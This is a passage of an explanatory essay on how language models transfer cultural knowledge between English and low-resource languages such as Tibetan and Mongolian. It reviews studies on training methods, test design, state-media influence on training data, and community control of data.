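| Science exam questions | about 25% | 29.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% |
| Choosing the ending of a story | 50% | 50.0% | 60.8% | 73.0% |
| Finding the exact answer in a passage | – | 19.3% | 49.4% | 59.2% |

The science questions and stories are translated from English. The passages were written in Tibetan, but each contains the answer to its question, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss culturally grounded knowledge. The model may have learned a great deal about Tibetan culture from the books, but these scores can't show it. Testing the model on the open culture questions in CMiLBench would be one way to find out.

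A smaller study suggests that a model can improve on fluency measures without producing usable language. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instruction examples, most of them in Tibetan or about translating into it. Perplexity on Tibetan text fell from 2.98 to 1.61 after the first stage and 1.54 after the second. BLEU scores for Chinese-to-Tibetan translation rose from 0.046 to 0.261, but both are close to zero if they are on BLEU's usual 100-point scale. A second measure, which counts matching strings of characters, supports that reading, since it reached only 6.6 out of 100. The study did not test cultural knowledge.

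### What Japanese text added

Takase and Honda (2026) did test cultural knowledge in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They used three sets of questions about Japan to compare four models, which other developers had trained further on Japanese, with the original models. The averages below are calculated from the three scores.

| Model trained further on Japanese | Starting model | Average before | Average after |
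|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 69.8 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| ELYZA-Shortcut-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-bakeneko-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 56.0 | 55.7 |

Three models improved on every set, while the fourth scored slightly lower on two and higher on one. Better cultural knowledge did not always come with better overall performance in Japanese. For example, ABEJA's score on Japanese math problems fell from 76% to 33%.

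The researchers then estimated the compute used to train each model on Japanese text by multiplying the model's size by the number of Japanese tokens in its training. Cultural scores rose with the logarithm of that compute. Models built from a mainly English model followed about the same line as models trained on a lot of Japanese from the beginning. Sarashina2.2, a three-billion-parameter model of the latter kind, averaged 67.4, well above the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

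This pattern suggests that the models learned most of the tested facts from Japanese text. If English training had supplied many facts usable in Japanese, the models trained first on English should have scored higher than their Japanese training alone would predict. But the line accounts for only 57% of the variation in scores, so English may still have contributed moderately.

A logarithmic relationship makes further gains difficult for Tibetan. Each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, and Yang and colleagues had to gather all the text they could find to reach about 10 billion tokens. Repeating that text or enlarging the model would use more computing power without adding any facts.

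### Culture learned in one language and tested in English

Some early evidence that cultural knowledge learned in a low-resource language can transfer to English comes from Basque. *BertaQA* (2024) contains trivia questions in Basque and English, some about the Basque Country and some about the wider world. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque, did better than Llama 2 on the local questions, even when they were in English, and worse on the global ones. Transfer may be easier from Basque than from Tibetan, however, because Basque uses the Latin alphabet, so the names of singers, writers and towns look much the same in Basque and English.

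Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave four models questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in machine-translated English. All four models scored 3 to 10 points higher on the Korean questions in Korean than in English, but two did better on the Arabic questions in English.

They also trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 statements about Korean culture and tested it on the 1,345 cultural questions in CLIcK, the Korean test used in the four-language experiment.

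| Training text | Questions in Korean | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Korean statements | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| English translations | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Korean statements with the prefix "Let's think in Korean" | 66.0% | 64.5% |

In the second row, neither the Korean nor the English score rose, so the result doesn't show whether new Korean knowledge would have reached English. The researchers had not chosen the statements to match the test questions, and the model apparently learned little from them that the test covered, which left almost nothing to transfer. The gains in the last two rows are about 25 questions each and could be luck.

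Telling the models to think in Korean and answer in English, without any training, raised their English scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points. A model can therefore have some Korean knowledge that it doesn't use when it answers in English, but this instruction recovers little of it.

### Machine-translated text

Where native text is scarce, researchers can translate text from a larger language. For *CUTE*, Zhuang and Sun (2025) translated Chinese web pages into Tibetan, Uyghur and English. Three native speakers of Tibetan rated 500 of the Tibetan translations at 8.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.1 for the English ones. The collection has two sets of about 25 gigabytes each: a parallel set with the same content in all four languages, and a set whose content differs between languages.

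The researchers trained one version of Llama 2 on each set. They then taught both versions each task in Chinese or English and tested them in Tibetan. For translation, they supplied three examples instead.

| Test in Tibetan | Llama 2 | Non-parallel set | Parallel set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a text's topic | 26.1% | 49.9% | 51.1% |
| Exact answers from a passage, task taught in Chinese | 7.7% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
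| Exact answers from a passage, task taught in English | 6.1% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Translation from Chinese (BLEU) | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having Tibetan text at all, and parallel content added only one or two points. The comparison between bridged and unbridged runs is separate, and both of those runs used identical sentences.

None of these tasks concerns Tibetan culture. The translated text covers a Tibetan custom only if the original Chinese pages did. Zhuang and Sun warn that machine translation may also lose expressions specific to Tibetan and Uyghur culture.

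In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) measured what translated text adds to native text in Chichewa, a language of Malawi. Their four-billion-parameter model's average score across a range of tests rose from 40.0 to 48.8 after further training on Chichewa web text. Having a language model clean up and rewrite that text raised the average to 49.4, and mixing in English text raised it to 49.6. Adding Chichewa translations of English educational pages brought it to 51.8. Native text produced about three-quarters of the total gain.

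The tests were mostly translations from English, which may favor a model trained on translated English pages. A test of Malawian customs might show a smaller benefit. The rewriting is also risky for cultural text because the language model expands on the original. If it has little information about the custom described, it can add errors to one of the few accurate texts about it.

Still, translation could efficiently add cultural facts that appear in English text but not in native text. If the rates Gaber and colleagues found for English and Arabic also hold for English and Tibetan, one accurate Tibetan translation of an article about a custom might improve a model's answers in Tibetan more than a dozen new English articles would. The translation projects above used general web and educational text, so they don't test this.

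### Replacing words in English text

Sedova and colleagues developed LINK, a method that needs only a bilingual dictionary. Before training, a program replaces some words in English documents with their dictionary translations. In a German example from a recipe, "Add the cinnamon, oregano and red wine" becomes "Add der Zimtbaum, oregano und rot Wein". Five of the seven words have changed, or 71%, close to the researchers' target of 70% per document.

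The result is not correct German, since *Zimtbaum* means "cinnamon tree" and "rot" lacks its ending. The program doesn't check grammar or context because its only purpose is to put words from the two languages side by side. To predict "Wein" after "oregano und rot", the model has to use what it learned from English recipes.

In the main experiment, the program altered 90% of the English documents, so it could replace at most 63% of all English words. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on this text plus about 350 million tokens of the other language, which made up 2.5% of the mixture. In a more cautious version, they altered only the scientific documents, about 4.5% of the English text. The table shows average accuracy on question sets originally written in English.

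| Language | No replacement | 90% of documents | Science only | English: no replacement | English: 90% of documents | English: science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 | 56.2 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| French | 44.5 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 57.0 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
| Chinese | 47.8 | 49.0 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| Hindi | 38.4 | 39.6 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 56.4 |

Replacing words throughout the text raised scores by about one point in each other language but lowered English scores by between one and four points. Limiting the replacements to science avoided most of the drop in English but eliminated the gain in Hindi.

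The researchers only simulated scarcity in these four languages, by using a small sample of each. Results in truly low-resource languages were mixed. In Swahili, the science-only version raised the average from 48.5 to 50.1, and in Yorùbá the broader version raised it from 40.0 to 40.7. Both versions lowered the score in Igbo. In Amharic, which has its own script, a model trained without any English did best. Dictionary size may explain part of the mixed results, since there were 48,195 entries for German, 4,197 for Swahili and only about 700 for Yorùbá. Cultural terms are also harder to link, because a dictionary that covers "barley" may have no English entry for the name of a local festival.

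### Why a similar method seemed to fail

Gaber and colleagues also swapped words between languages, and their equivalence score for English and Arabic stayed between −1.2% and 2.2%, compared with 0.9% without swapping. This doesn't contradict the LINK results, because those measure how many more questions a model answers correctly, while the equivalence score compares the value of reading a fact in one language with the value of reading it in the other.

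A small equivalence can produce a gain like LINK's. In one of Gaber and colleagues' models, a thousand readings of a fact in the language of the question added 49 points to accuracy. With an equivalence of 2.2%, a thousand readings in the other language would add about 1.1 points, which would be negligible in their study but is about the size of LINK's improvement.

LINK's scores can also rise without any transfer of facts. A model trained on thousands of English sentences containing Hindi words may learn what those words mean and then understand Hindi questions better. This would affect the equivalence score less, because the model would also learn more from each Hindi document.

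Another difference is that Gaber and colleagues excluded the documents containing their invented facts from the swapping. This alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, because when Sedova and colleagues altered everything except the scientific text, accuracy on science questions still rose, from 38.1% to 40.5% in German and from 33.3% to 35.9% in Hindi. The model must have benefited from a better grasp of the vocabulary or from links that extended to unaltered text, but these scores don't distinguish between the two.

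Two studies of small models trained on mixed-language text had different results. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on English, Dutch and Chinese text in which a language model had switched words and sentences between languages. The models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation became more alike, especially when the two languages used different scripts, and stayed that way after further training on ordinary text. Scores on a general test suite improved when training moved from mixed words to mixed sentences to single-language documents. But *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that mixing helped with English and Dutch, while models trained on mixed English and Chinese did worse than an ordinary bilingual model.

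### Converting the script

Oji and colleagues suggest adding transliterated text, meaning text converted to another alphabet, to see whether it strengthens transfer into Persian. Zhuang, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Lingual Transfer through Reversible Transliteration*, tried a version of this for Tibetan, Uyghur and traditional Mongolian. Their scheme lets a program always restore the original spelling, which isn't always possible with ordinary romanization because it loses distinctions.

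They counted how often each character appears in 3,000 texts per language, then gave each of 162 characters a code made of either one capital letter or a capital followed by a small letter. The most common characters got the one-letter codes, and the codes are unrelated to pronunciation. For example, the dot that separates Tibetan syllables became "C", and the Mongolian letter *a* became "E". Because every code starts with a capital, a string such as "CBzE" can only be split into C, Bz and E, so a program can turn it back into the original characters.

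The researchers converted the training text, continued training Llama 2 on it, and taught the model its tasks in Chinese or English. When a user writes in Tibetan, one program converts the question into codes and another converts the answer back.

A second version replaced the codes with single tokens that Llama 2 already had. This shortened the text, because 107 of the 162 characters had originally taken four tokens each. A third version added new tokens for common sequences. The table compares all three versions with ordinary romanization and with adding vocabulary entries in the original scripts.

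| Method | Tibetan topics | Mongolian topics | Exact answers from Tibetan passages | Chinese to Tibetan (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary entries | 54.0% | 64.5% | 11.5% | 5.0 |
| Ordinary romanization | 49.4% | 64.9% | 12.0% | 4.5 |
| Letter codes | 52.2% | 66.5% | 15.5% | 5.7 |
| Existing single tokens | 54.1% | 61.3% | 16.0% | 6.3 |
| Single tokens plus common sequences | 50.5% | 61.3% | 14.8% | 3.8 |

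The codes helped most with reading passages. Results on identifying topics were mixed. Always choosing the most common topic would score 31% in Tibetan and 47% in Mongolian. Shorter text does not explain the reading gains, because existing single tokens gave better answers than new vocabulary entries, even though they cut the number of Tibetan tokens less than twofold and the new entries cut it almost sevenfold.

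None of these tests required cultural knowledge either. There is also little reason to expect the codes to carry facts over from English, because they don't make a Tibetan word resemble its English translation. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help Gaber and colleagues' models share facts between Arabic and English.

### Supplying a document with the question

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if it receives a text that states it. *From Facts to Folklore* tested this with 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia, about 44% of them cultural. A language model used a passage about each term to write a question. Six models then answered the questions with and without the passages.

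| Model | Question alone | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Saba | 29.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 27.0% | 85.6% |

Every model gained more than 30 points, and the one that did worst from memory did best with the passage. But this is close to an ideal case, because each model received the very passage from which the question came. In ordinary use, a search program has to find it. If the search succeeds with probability $r$, and a wrong passage does no harm, accuracy is

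$$A = r\,A_{\text{with}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{without}}$$

For GPT-4o, a search that succeeded half the time would give 58%.

Search is especially weak for Tibetan and Mongolian, where Zhang and colleagues had to match words instead of meanings. The model must also be able to read the passages that the search returns. Qwen2.5-7B found the exact answer in fewer than one in five Tibetan passages before its Tibetan training and in about half afterwards. Training on native text can therefore make supplied documents more useful, even if it teaches the model few of the tested facts.

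### When the fact is missing from the text

What each method can do for a question in Tibetan depends on where someone has written the fact down.

| Method | Fact only in Tibetan text | Fact only in English text |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Tibetan text | Can teach the fact directly | Can help the model understand the question |
| Translating English text into Tibetan | Can improve the model's general Tibetan | Can teach the fact directly if the translation is accurate |
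| Parallel sentences or word replacement | May help the model read Tibetan | May make the fact usable in Tibetan, with small effects so far |
| Converting the script | May make Tibetan text easier to learn from | No evidence of help with facts |
| Supplying a document | Works if the search finds it and the model can read it | Could work if the model can answer in Tibetan from an English document |

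None of these methods can supply a fact on its own if the fact appears in neither language, but it may exist in a third. The questions about Tibetans and Mongols in the four-language experiment came from a Chinese book, and translating such books could add facts that English and Tibetan websites both lack. If nobody has described a custom in writing, someone who knows it would have to write it down or record it, and agree to its use. A search program could find the new document immediately, but a model would need further training to learn from it. That training might have to include several differently worded accounts, since a model can easily forget a fact it has read only once.

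## What does uneven transfer mean for speakers?

Uneven transfer raises two concerns for speakers of Tibetan and Mongolian. The first is fairness of service, because they may get worse answers about their own culture in their own language than English readers get in English, even when the model learned the facts from Tibetan or Mongolian text. The second is representation, meaning whose account of the culture a model learns and whose account a test treats as correct. Better transfer could ease the first problem and worsen the second, for example if a model gave Tibetan users a foreign travel writer's account of a festival in fluent Tibetan.

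### Wrong answers in good prose

When a model writes fluent Tibetan, readers don't see the clumsy phrasing that would alert them that the content may also be wrong. Beibitkhan calls this the "fluency illusion" and argues that it can deceive people who have no way to check an answer in English.

The pattern in Beibitkhan's test is clearest without Aya Expanse, the model that caused nearly all the loss of fluency. The published scores imply that the other seven models were almost perfectly fluent in Mongolian but averaged only about 70% to 72% for accuracy. In English, the same seven were perfectly fluent, with accuracy somewhere between 75% and 83%.

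The harm to users depends on how many wrong answers they believe. If a model gets a share $w$ of questions wrong and users believe a share $b$ of those wrong answers, the share of questions that leave them with a false belief is

$$w \times b$$

A more accurate model could mislead speakers more often if its fluency makes its errors more believable. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model writes broken Tibetan and answers 50% of questions wrongly, and users believe 20% of those wrong answers. They are then misled on 10% of questions. If a newer model answers only 30% wrongly but writes Tibetan so well that users believe 80% of its wrong answers, they are misled on 24%. The researchers who tested models in Tibetan and Mongolian graded the answers but did not observe users, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured.

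Speakers may also have to do more to get a suitable answer. As described earlier, models often gave American answers to questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali unless the user named a country. To test the effect of naming one, Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence about where the user lived. With the sentence, the stories were more alike, and a language model acting as judge rated them as more stereotypical. The increase in similarity was clear for the two Gemma 2 models but within the margin of error for GPT-4o. A Bengali user may therefore have to choose between a story set in America and a more stereotypical one about Bengal.

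### Is the flow into English unjust?

The one-way flow of knowledge from low-resource languages to English is arguably unjust, because speakers of those languages contribute to models that work less well for them. Suppose a company trains a model on a Mongolian teacher's article about a wedding custom without asking permission or offering payment. A tourist can then ask about the custom in English and get a good answer, but the teacher's pupils get a poor one when they ask in Mongolian about something the model learned from English.

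The experiment by Zhang and colleagues only modestly supports this argument, because the models were small and part of their advantage on English questions may come from retaining English better. Nobody has shown how much a commercial model's English answers depend on Tibetan or Mongolian text.

One reply is that the tourist's gain does not harm the teacher, and that knowledge in English reaches many people with a claim to it. Some children of Tibetan emigrants, for example, read English more easily than Tibetan. A model that has learned from Tibetan text and answers in English may help them reconnect with their grandparents' customs.

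Another reply is that many speakers are bilingual and can ask in a language the model handles better. The native speakers who translated the questions for Zhang and colleagues were all proficient in Chinese. But the researchers recruited them at universities, so their proficiency is weak evidence about older people or herders. Switching to Chinese can also change the content of an answer, at least on politics, as the evidence below shows. And if people have to switch languages to get a good answer, they have one less reason to use their own.

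Some communities don't want outsiders to collect all their knowledge. Tibetan Buddhist tradition reserves certain tantric teachings for people a teacher has initiated. The custodians of these teachings would not welcome better transfer of them into or out of English.

The direction in which knowledge flows is therefore a weak basis for complaint by itself. If the company took the article without asking and then provided a poor service in Mongolian, that would be unfair to the teacher even if no English reader learned anything from the article.

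### Language policy

Whether bilingual speakers can freely choose a language also depends on their schooling. China's constitution gives every ethnic group the freedom to use and develop its own language. It also commits the state to promoting standard Chinese nationwide. The government says that its schools in minority regions respect both aims, that pupils need Chinese for university and work, and that a common language strengthens national unity. Critics say Chinese is replacing the other languages in the classroom.

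In 2020, the regional government of Inner Mongolia began to replace Mongolian-language textbooks with national Chinese-language ones in language and literature, politics, and history. Many parents kept their children out of school in protest. Officials replied that other subjects would continue in Mongolian and that the hours of Mongolian lessons would not change. Human rights groups saw the new textbooks as a step toward ending Mongolian-language education.

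Boarding schools are the main point of dispute in Tibetan areas. In February 2023, three independent United Nations experts said that these schools affected about a million Tibetan children, and that they taught almost entirely in Chinese and served to assimilate the children. The Chinese government rejected this, saying that attendance is voluntary, that boarding is practical where people live far apart, and that pupils also study Tibetan.

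Huang and colleagues, some of whom work at Tibet University in Lhasa, write that Tibetan is actively used in religion, local education, broadcasting and literature. They also call it a symbol of identity and resistance, especially among exiles and in places where speakers are shifting to another language or face political pressure.

Schooling affects both current users and the text available to train future models. Pupils who learn to write mainly in Chinese will probably publish less in Tibetan or Mongolian as adults, and the text in those languages will come from a narrower group of writers.

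### The government book behind the questions

The Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian questions in the four-language experiment come from *Ethnic Minorities in China*, a book by the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, the government department responsible for policy on ethnic groups. Zhang and colleagues used the 2009 edition. GPT-4o, an American company's model, wrote the questions from the book, so they reflect both the department's choice of facts and the model's selection from them.

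An official source can still be accurate. The Commission has no obvious reason to misstate how often the Tibetan calendar has a leap month. Official exams also shaped the Korean questions, but Korean institutions wrote those exams in Korean about their own country. The Tibetan and Mongolian questions come from a central government's description of minorities, written in the majority's language.

The native speakers who checked the questions objected only to 2% of the Mongolian ones, which is five or six questions if the set had 276. Zhang and colleagues do not say what was wrong with them. They write that the check guarantees a dataset without inaccurate or offensive descriptions, but such a check cannot guarantee that.

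| Problem | Would the check find it? |
|---|---|
| A question gets a well-known custom wrong | Probably |
| A question presents one region's custom as everyone's | Only if the checker knows other regions |
| A question gives one side of a disputed event | Only if the checker objects and feels free to say so |
| The whole set leaves out an important subject | No, because checkers judged the questions one at a time |
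| The Tibetan translation sounds unnatural | No, because the translation came after the check |

The checkers accepted all 268 Tibetan questions, which is reassuring about plain errors. If five questions were wrong and the checkers had an even chance of noticing each mistake, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$). But their acceptance gives no information about kinds of problems they would never notice or report.

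A book about Tibetan life for general readers might describe festivals, clothing and livestock at length but say little about religious authority, exile or the boarding schools. The questions drawn from it could all be accurate, and a model that answered them all correctly could still have learned a very selective account.

### Could the answer key affect the measured transfer?

The choice of source could also distort the measured transfer between languages. Suppose a question described the events of 1951 as the "peaceful liberation" of Tibet, the Chinese government's term. Many English texts call them an invasion or annexation. A model that carried the English account into Tibetan would be marked wrong, although transfer had occurred. News and government text from China would agree with the book, so a model that carried that account into English would be marked right.

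Disagreements of this kind would make transfer from English look weaker and transfer into English look stronger, the pattern Zhang and colleagues report for Tibetan and Mongolian. They would also lower the count of English documents that state a tested "fact", because documents that give a different account would not be counted. The frequency hypothesis would then look better supported than it is.

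The effect is probably small, because English and Chinese sources seldom disagree about food, clothing or the calendar. Researchers could easily check its size by leaving out the questions on which English Wikipedia and the book disagree and calculating the transfer again.

### Who wrote the training text?

The experiment's Tibetan and Mongolian training text came from *MC²*. Zhang, Tao and colleagues found websites for this collection through search engines, web portals, links, social media recommendations and the addresses in older collections. All the Mongolian text and about three-quarters of the Tibetan text came from their crawl of these sites, so the list of websites largely determined whose writing the models learned from.

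The paper does not name the sites. The researchers warn that the news articles may contain their publishers' biases. They left out books because of copyright. Tibetan Wikipedia, which volunteers write, supplied 127 megabytes of the Tibetan text, at most 6% of the total.

Some details suggest that the text comes from official publishers. The one sample record on the *MC²* dataset page is a Kazakh bulletin from Xinhua, the state news agency, listing deputy secretaries-general of the Communist Party's 2017 congress. Zhang, Tao and colleagues found that 9% of the documents in the Uyghur part of CulturaX, an older web collection, came from the Kazakh-language site of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Software had mistaken the Kazakh for Uyghur. The researchers also note that minority-language sites often repost one another's articles.

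Neither example is in Tibetan or Mongolian, and neither shows how much of *MC²* comes from the state. But each record in the dataset includes a web address, so anyone can count the publishers.

A comparable collection does name its sources. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CMHG*, gathered articles and their headlines from websites in China.

| Language | Articles | Government documents | News |
|---|---|---|---|
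| Tibetan | 100,000 | 66% | 34% |
| Uyghur | 50,000 | 85% | 15% |
| Mongolian | 50,000 | 100% | 0% |

The Tibetan sites include China Tibet News Network and the Qinghai Tibetan Language Radio and TV Station, but also a site about Bon, a Tibetan religion distinct from Buddhism. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of Mongolian news to the limited news media in the language. That explanation is hard to reconcile with *MC²*, where news forms the majority, unless the two groups classified the news on government websites differently. In any case, we can learn little about authorship from the distinction between news and government websites, because the Chinese state also controls the licensed news outlets.

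*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured the share of state media in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web collection. State media outlets published 17.8% of its Uyghur pages and 5.3% of its Kazakh pages, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The study counts editorially independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, as state media if a government funds or manages them. It also classifies Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, as controlled, so the Uyghur figure doesn't show how much text came from Beijing.

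Tibetan is not among the 14 languages with the highest shares, the lowest of which is 5.1%. Its share may not be lower than that, because the list excludes languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, and Tibetan probably has fewer.

### One language, two communities

A model trained on text in a speaker's language can learn to give answers that fit a different community that shares the language. Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested this with Kazakh, which people write in Arabic script in China and in Cyrillic in Kazakhstan. They trained one model on about 900 megabytes of text in each script and asked 25 questions, each with one answer that fits China and one that fits Kazakhstan. For example, "The currency used here is ____" could end with the renminbi or the tenge.

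The model trained on Arabic-script text chose the Chinese answer to 21 of the 25 questions. The Cyrillic model chose the Chinese answer to 11 and the Kazakh answer to the other 14. Random choice would produce 14 or more Kazakh answers about a third of the time, so only the Arabic-script model clearly favored one country's answers. Still, the two models differed in which country they treated as "here", even though both had learned Kazakh.

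The same could happen with Mongolian, which is also written in different scripts on either side of a border, mainly Cyrillic in Mongolia and the traditional script in China. Nobody has tested this, but training on Cyrillic text might improve a model's Mongolian while also teaching it the holidays, institutions and school history of Mongolia. Mongols in China might find this second perspective useful or foreign.

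### From official text to a model's answers

The best evidence that official text changes a model's answers comes from politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the wording of Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

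The 1.64% figure is about eight times the share that Li, Haider and colleagues report for Chinese, but the two measure different things. Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues matched wording wherever it appeared, which also caught reposted articles. Classifying text in a Tibetan collection by publisher would likewise miss official text on private sites.

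Waight and colleagues then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on such articles. After only 6,400 documents, its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Stronger transfer would therefore carry attitudes between languages along with facts.

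Commercial models show a matching pattern. In a blind comparison, nine people judged answers about China's leaders and institutions to be more favorable in Chinese than in English 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models favored the government more in the local language where the media were less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same result in a repeat with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The comparison between countries is a correlation, but the training experiment shows that media text can have this effect.

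The sources users see also depend on the language they use. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when people in 16 countries asked AI systems questions in the national language, 16.7% of the citations to domestic outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. These figures are closer to measuring an effect on users than benchmark scores are, but they don't show what users came to believe.

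None of this research covers Tibetan or traditional Mongolian. The comparisons use national languages, and the questions concern politics rather than food or festivals. A model that learned about butter sculptures from a county government's website may describe them well. The risk is greater where culture and politics overlap, as with the recognition of reincarnated lamas, the history of monasteries, or why herders moved into towns.

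Supplying documents with the question can greatly improve accuracy, but it doesn't remove the problem. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, the models' answers on territorial disputes shifted toward that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language articles aimed at foreigners.

### Who builds the models?

Public institutions in China do much of the work on Tibetan models. Huang and colleagues describe a series of projects by researchers at Tibet University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. These include the curated 11-billion-token collection mentioned earlier, a model called Sun-Shine trained on it, and a later family of models, Sunshine-thinking, that write out their reasoning in Tibetan. The survey's list of institutions also includes a State Key Laboratory of Tibetan Intelligence in Lhasa.

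Sunshine-thinking was trained to reason on examples generated by other large language models, so some of its Tibetan training text was not written by people. The expert-curated collection covers everyday communication, medicine and law as well as religion, so it could correct the bias toward scripture in public Tibetan text.

Xu and colleagues work mainly at Minzu University of China in Beijing, which is under the same Commission that wrote the book behind the test questions. Their laboratory belongs to the Ministry of Education, and its name combines "ethnic language intelligent analysis" with "security governance". Tools that help people search and summarize Tibetan text can also help officials monitor it. The laboratory's name suggests the ministry is interested in both uses, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used this dataset for surveillance.

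Tibetan and Mongolian scholars work in these institutions and have skills and funding that few others have, so the institutions and the community are not simply opposed. Nyima Tashi of Tibet University, for example, is one of the Tibetan survey's two lead authors. However, these scholars face more limits than developers outside China on including material that the government dislikes. Egune AI, a company in Mongolia, builds commercial models for Mongolian, but the country mainly uses Cyrillic script, so its models may do little for readers of the traditional script in China.

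### Community control of data

The CARE principles are one answer to the question of who should decide. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should benefit from data about itself and have a say in how others use it. Those who use the data should be able to show how they support the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first.

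In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps the data under a license named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and their use must benefit Māori. Speakers knew whom they were helping, which may be why so many took part.

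*MC²* takes the opposite approach. Its makers state that they own none of the text, and they give up their own rights in the collection under the CC0 license so that anyone can use it for any purpose. They promise to remove a work from later releases if its owner asks, but the owner first has to learn that the collection exists, and removal doesn't affect models already trained on it. Open release did, however, allow Zhang and colleagues to run their experiment, and it lets others check their work.

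Chen and colleagues, who adapted a small model to Tibetan, write that developers should involve Tibetan communities and respect cultural ownership. Following that advice is harder for Tibetan than for Māori. Te Hiku, a Māori-run organization, can grant or refuse permission. The Chinese government and the exile administration in India each claim to speak for Tibetans, and neither would accept a license that the other controlled. The Chinese government also holds that the country has no Indigenous peoples, so the CARE principles have no official standing in China.

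Smaller organizations could still have some control. A monastery could decide which of its texts a developer may use, or a publisher could ask its authors whether a developer may use their work.

Withholding text also has a drawback. Li, Haider and colleagues found that among English-language state media pages in web crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They trace the last sharp rise to publishers that blocked web crawlers, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. The figures depend on which year's classification they apply, but the rise is large either way. If independent Tibetan writers all refused to let developers use their work, models would learn about Tibet only from the remaining sources.

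### Fairer tests

Test writers have more freedom than developers because a useful test needs only a few hundred questions. The speakers who choose the topics for a Tibetan test should include people from all three dialect areas, monks and nuns as well as laypeople, and Tibetans outside China. They should also write the questions in Tibetan rather than translate them.

Some disagreements will remain. If families in Amdo and Lhasa celebrate the new year differently, test writers can accept both answers or name the region in the question. For disputed history, such as the events of 1951, they can ask what the Chinese government and the exile administration each claim instead of treating one account as fact. This also tests more knowledge, because the model has to explain both views rather than repeat one.

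Reviewers should see the whole set of questions, not just individual ones, so they can say what is missing. They should also be able to object anonymously. Publishing the source of each answer would let researchers report scores separately for questions from government books, community writers and foreign scholars. If a model did well only on the first group, its average score would not show that it had learned mainly the government's account.

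Several people should review each question. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid their translators, having five people review every Tibetan question would cost only about $1,340. It would be much harder to find reviewers who disagree with one another and can safely say so.
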